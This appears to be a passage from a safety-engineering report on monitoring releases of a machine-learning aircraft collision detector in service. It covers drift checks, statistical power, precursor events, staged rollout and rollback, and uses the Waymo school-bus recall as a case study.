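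Data drift can't reveal a worse release, because the camera receives the same images whichever model processes them. It can show that the surroundings have changed in a way that matters for the current model, but only if the partner sets the drift thresholds by the effect on safety. With 25,000 encounters, the fleet can measure the share that happen over snow to within about 0.4 percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 11% is statistically clear. But in the safety case example, where the detector misses 5% of aircraft over snow and 1.2% elsewhere, this rise adds less than 0.04 percentage points to the overall miss rate.

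Fleet averages can also hide a large shift at one operator. If an operator moves ten aircraft to a mountain base and their share over snow goes from 10% to 60%, the share for the whole fleet of 200 rises only to 12.5%, far below the 20% limit. Those ten aircraft would then miss about 3.5% of the traffic they meet, against a 2% requirement. The plan above therefore measures the share for each operator.

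Changes in the model's output can reveal a bad release, but they are easy to misread. Each release flies in roughly one season, so if a model produces fewer tracks per hour in January than its predecessor did in October, the reason may only be that there were fewer aircraft to detect.

There are several ways to estimate accuracy itself without labels, and each depends on an assumption that can fail:

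- Reweighting by condition: the supplier multiplies the miss rate it measured in each condition by how often the fleet now meets that condition. This gave the 3.5% above. It fails if the model does worse over the new base's snow than over the snow in the test set.
- Average confidence: if confidence values match accuracy, a fall in the average from 95% to 90% means that false detections have doubled, from 5% to 10%. But a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar images, and an aircraft it missed completely has no confidence value to average.
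- Disagreement: if two releases disagree about whether an aircraft is present in 1% of encounters, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 1%. Agreement gives no upper limit, since both may miss the same gliders.

Every calculation on unlabelled images needs such an assumption, because a fleet whose detector misses every glider can produce the same log as a fleet that flies over forest where there are no gliders. The estimates are useful for deciding which clips to label first, but a partner should not use them as evidence that a release meets its requirement.

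### What 25,000 hours can reveal

Even with perfect records, a release may not fly long enough to show that it is worse. The table shows what happens if a new release doubles the old release's rate, assuming the partner knows the old rate exactly. The partner raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold, which is set as low as possible while keeping the chance of a false alarm to at most about 5% if the new release is no worse than the old one.

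| Rate with the old release | Expected events, old release | Expected events, new release | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 25 | 50 | 34 | 99% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 38% |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 9% |

A doubling from 25 events to 50 is hard to overlook, and the partner would have a 78% chance of an alarm after one month. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, the target for hazardous failures, there is a 61% chance that the worse release has no such failure during its whole time in service. To have the same 78% chance of an alarm at that rate, the fleet would have to fly one release for 833,000 hours, which would take more than eight years.

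Even when a failure does occur, counting it also gives little evidence that the current release is worse. If a tenth of all releases are twice as bad as they should be, one hazardous failure raises the chance that the current release is among them from 10% to only 15%. Investigators can learn far more by replaying the recording. If the previous release detects the aircraft in the same images and the current one doesn't, they have found a regression and can look for similar cases in the stored clips. This is a strong reason to save images as well as counts.

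More measurements mean more false alarms. A partner that tracks 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per release, will have at least one false alarm in 64% of its releases. Frequent checks have the same effect. With a weekly threshold of 38 misses, the chance of a false alarm is about 2.5% each week, but more than one in four over the 13 weeks of a release. After a few false alarms, staff may start to explain away later ones. Stricter thresholds help where events are common. If the partner waits for 41 late detections instead of 34, the chance of a false alarm falls to about one in 500, and the partner still catches a doubling in the rate of late detections about 91% of the time.

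### Do frequent events predict rare ones?

Since hazardous failures are too rare to count, partners will want to count something more common that leads to them. The reasoning is a simple product:

rate of hazardous failures = rate of precursors × chance that a precursor becomes hazardous

If late detections happen once per 1,000 hours and one in 100 becomes hazardous, hazardous failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If late detections double and that fraction stays the same, hazardous failures double too. The partner can see the doubling in late detections within a release.

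Retraining can change that proportion too. An aircraft on a collision course keeps a constant bearing, so until late it looks like a small dot that doesn't move. A new release might detect more aircraft overall but fewer of these dots. If late detections fell from 25 to 20 per release while the share that becomes hazardous rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 40, the indicator would improve but the expected number of hazardous failures would double, from 0.25 to 0.5.

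A precursor is more trustworthy the more it has in common with the accident. False alerts are common but have almost nothing to do with missed aircraft. Late detections are better precursors because the model missed a real aircraft in a series of images before finding it. Late detections of aircraft on a nearly constant bearing are better still, but there are fewer of them. A partner could count all three levels and distrust the overall figure if the narrower counts move the other way.

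### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis have been a public test of monitoring since 2025. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In September 2025 a media report showed a Waymo car passing a stopped bus in Atlanta, and the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *After NHTSA, US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Behavior*. By November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Cameras on the buses had recorded them, Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

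So the public evidence came from a journalist and from cameras that did not belong to Waymo. Waymo may have known of some cases from its own data. But when a car slows, stops and then drives on without a collision, its log looks much like that of a normal trip, unless software or a reviewer recognises that the bus was still loading.

Waymo finished updating all 2,895 affected cars on 17 November and filed a formal recall on 10 December, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). By 23 January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation, the cars had committed at least four more violations since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo said its performance had materially improved, and the early figures are consistent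 with that, since about ten violations would be expected at 1.5 a week over the roughly seven school weeks in between. But Waymo had described a fix meant to make the cars stop and stay stopped, not one that would only halve the violations.

The NTSB's preliminary findings cover one of the later cases, on 12 January. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A count of violations would group this case with perception failures, but the software had stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer, so retraining the model would not prevent a repeat.

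On 9 November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. In the school districts' early counts, most violations came before the update, so NHTSA must be working from a different or longer list. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's response that its cars had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car is cited only if someone records the violation and the police act on it.

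Waymo also argues that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, whose violations in Austin once exceeded 10,000 a year but have since fallen. Even if that is true, a regulator can't use the comparison to judge whether the update did what the recall promised. Field monitoring is harder for a traffic detector. School buses carry cameras, run on fixed routes and belong to a district that was willing to count violations, but nobody has mounted cameras on the gliders.

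### Staged rollout and rollback

A partner can limit the harm from a bad release by installing it on a few aircraft first, or by returning to the old one quickly once a problem appears. Staging reduces the number of aircraft exposed before anyone knows of the fault. It also reduces the data, as the first month of a release that doubles the rate of late detections shows:

| | All 200 aircraft | 20 aircraft |
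|---|---|---|
| Extra late detections | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance of an alarm by the end of the month | 78% | 23% |

With 20 aircraft, the partner avoids 90% of the harm in that month but will probably see nothing wrong and install the release everywhere. A small first stage works well, however, for catching frequent faults. If false alerts double from one per 20 hours to one per 10, the partner will receive about 83 from the 20 aircraft instead of 42, and can stop the rollout at that stage.

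A larger stage allows a fairer comparison. If half of the fleet installs the new release and the other half keeps the old one for three months, both halves fly in the same season, and the partner can estimate the old rate of late detections instead of assuming it. The result is less certain, however. If the new release doubled the rate, its half would have about 25 late detections against 12.5 in the other, and the partner would recognise the doubling about two times in three. Staging also delays improvements. While 20 aircraft try a good release for a month, the other 180 fly 7,500 hours with faults that the new release corrects.

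A rollback can't begin until monitoring has found the fault. Airlines took three days to return most of the affected A320s to earlier software, but they already knew about the problem. If it takes nine weeks to get from a clip to a decision, a fault that appears on the first day leads to a rollback in the tenth week, which spares the fleet at most four weeks with the bad release. Cutting the nine weeks to four would spare it up to nine weeks. Owners of light aircraft may also take longer than airlines to load the old version.

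Until they do, the partner can restrict the detector's use, for example by telling operators not to rely on it over forest. Restrictions take effect sooner than software changes, but companies may be reluctant to restrict their own products. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and according to CBS News, Waymo refused. A partner could avoid that argument during an incident by specifying in its SA-03 plan which count leads to a restriction, which leads to a rollback, and who gives the order.
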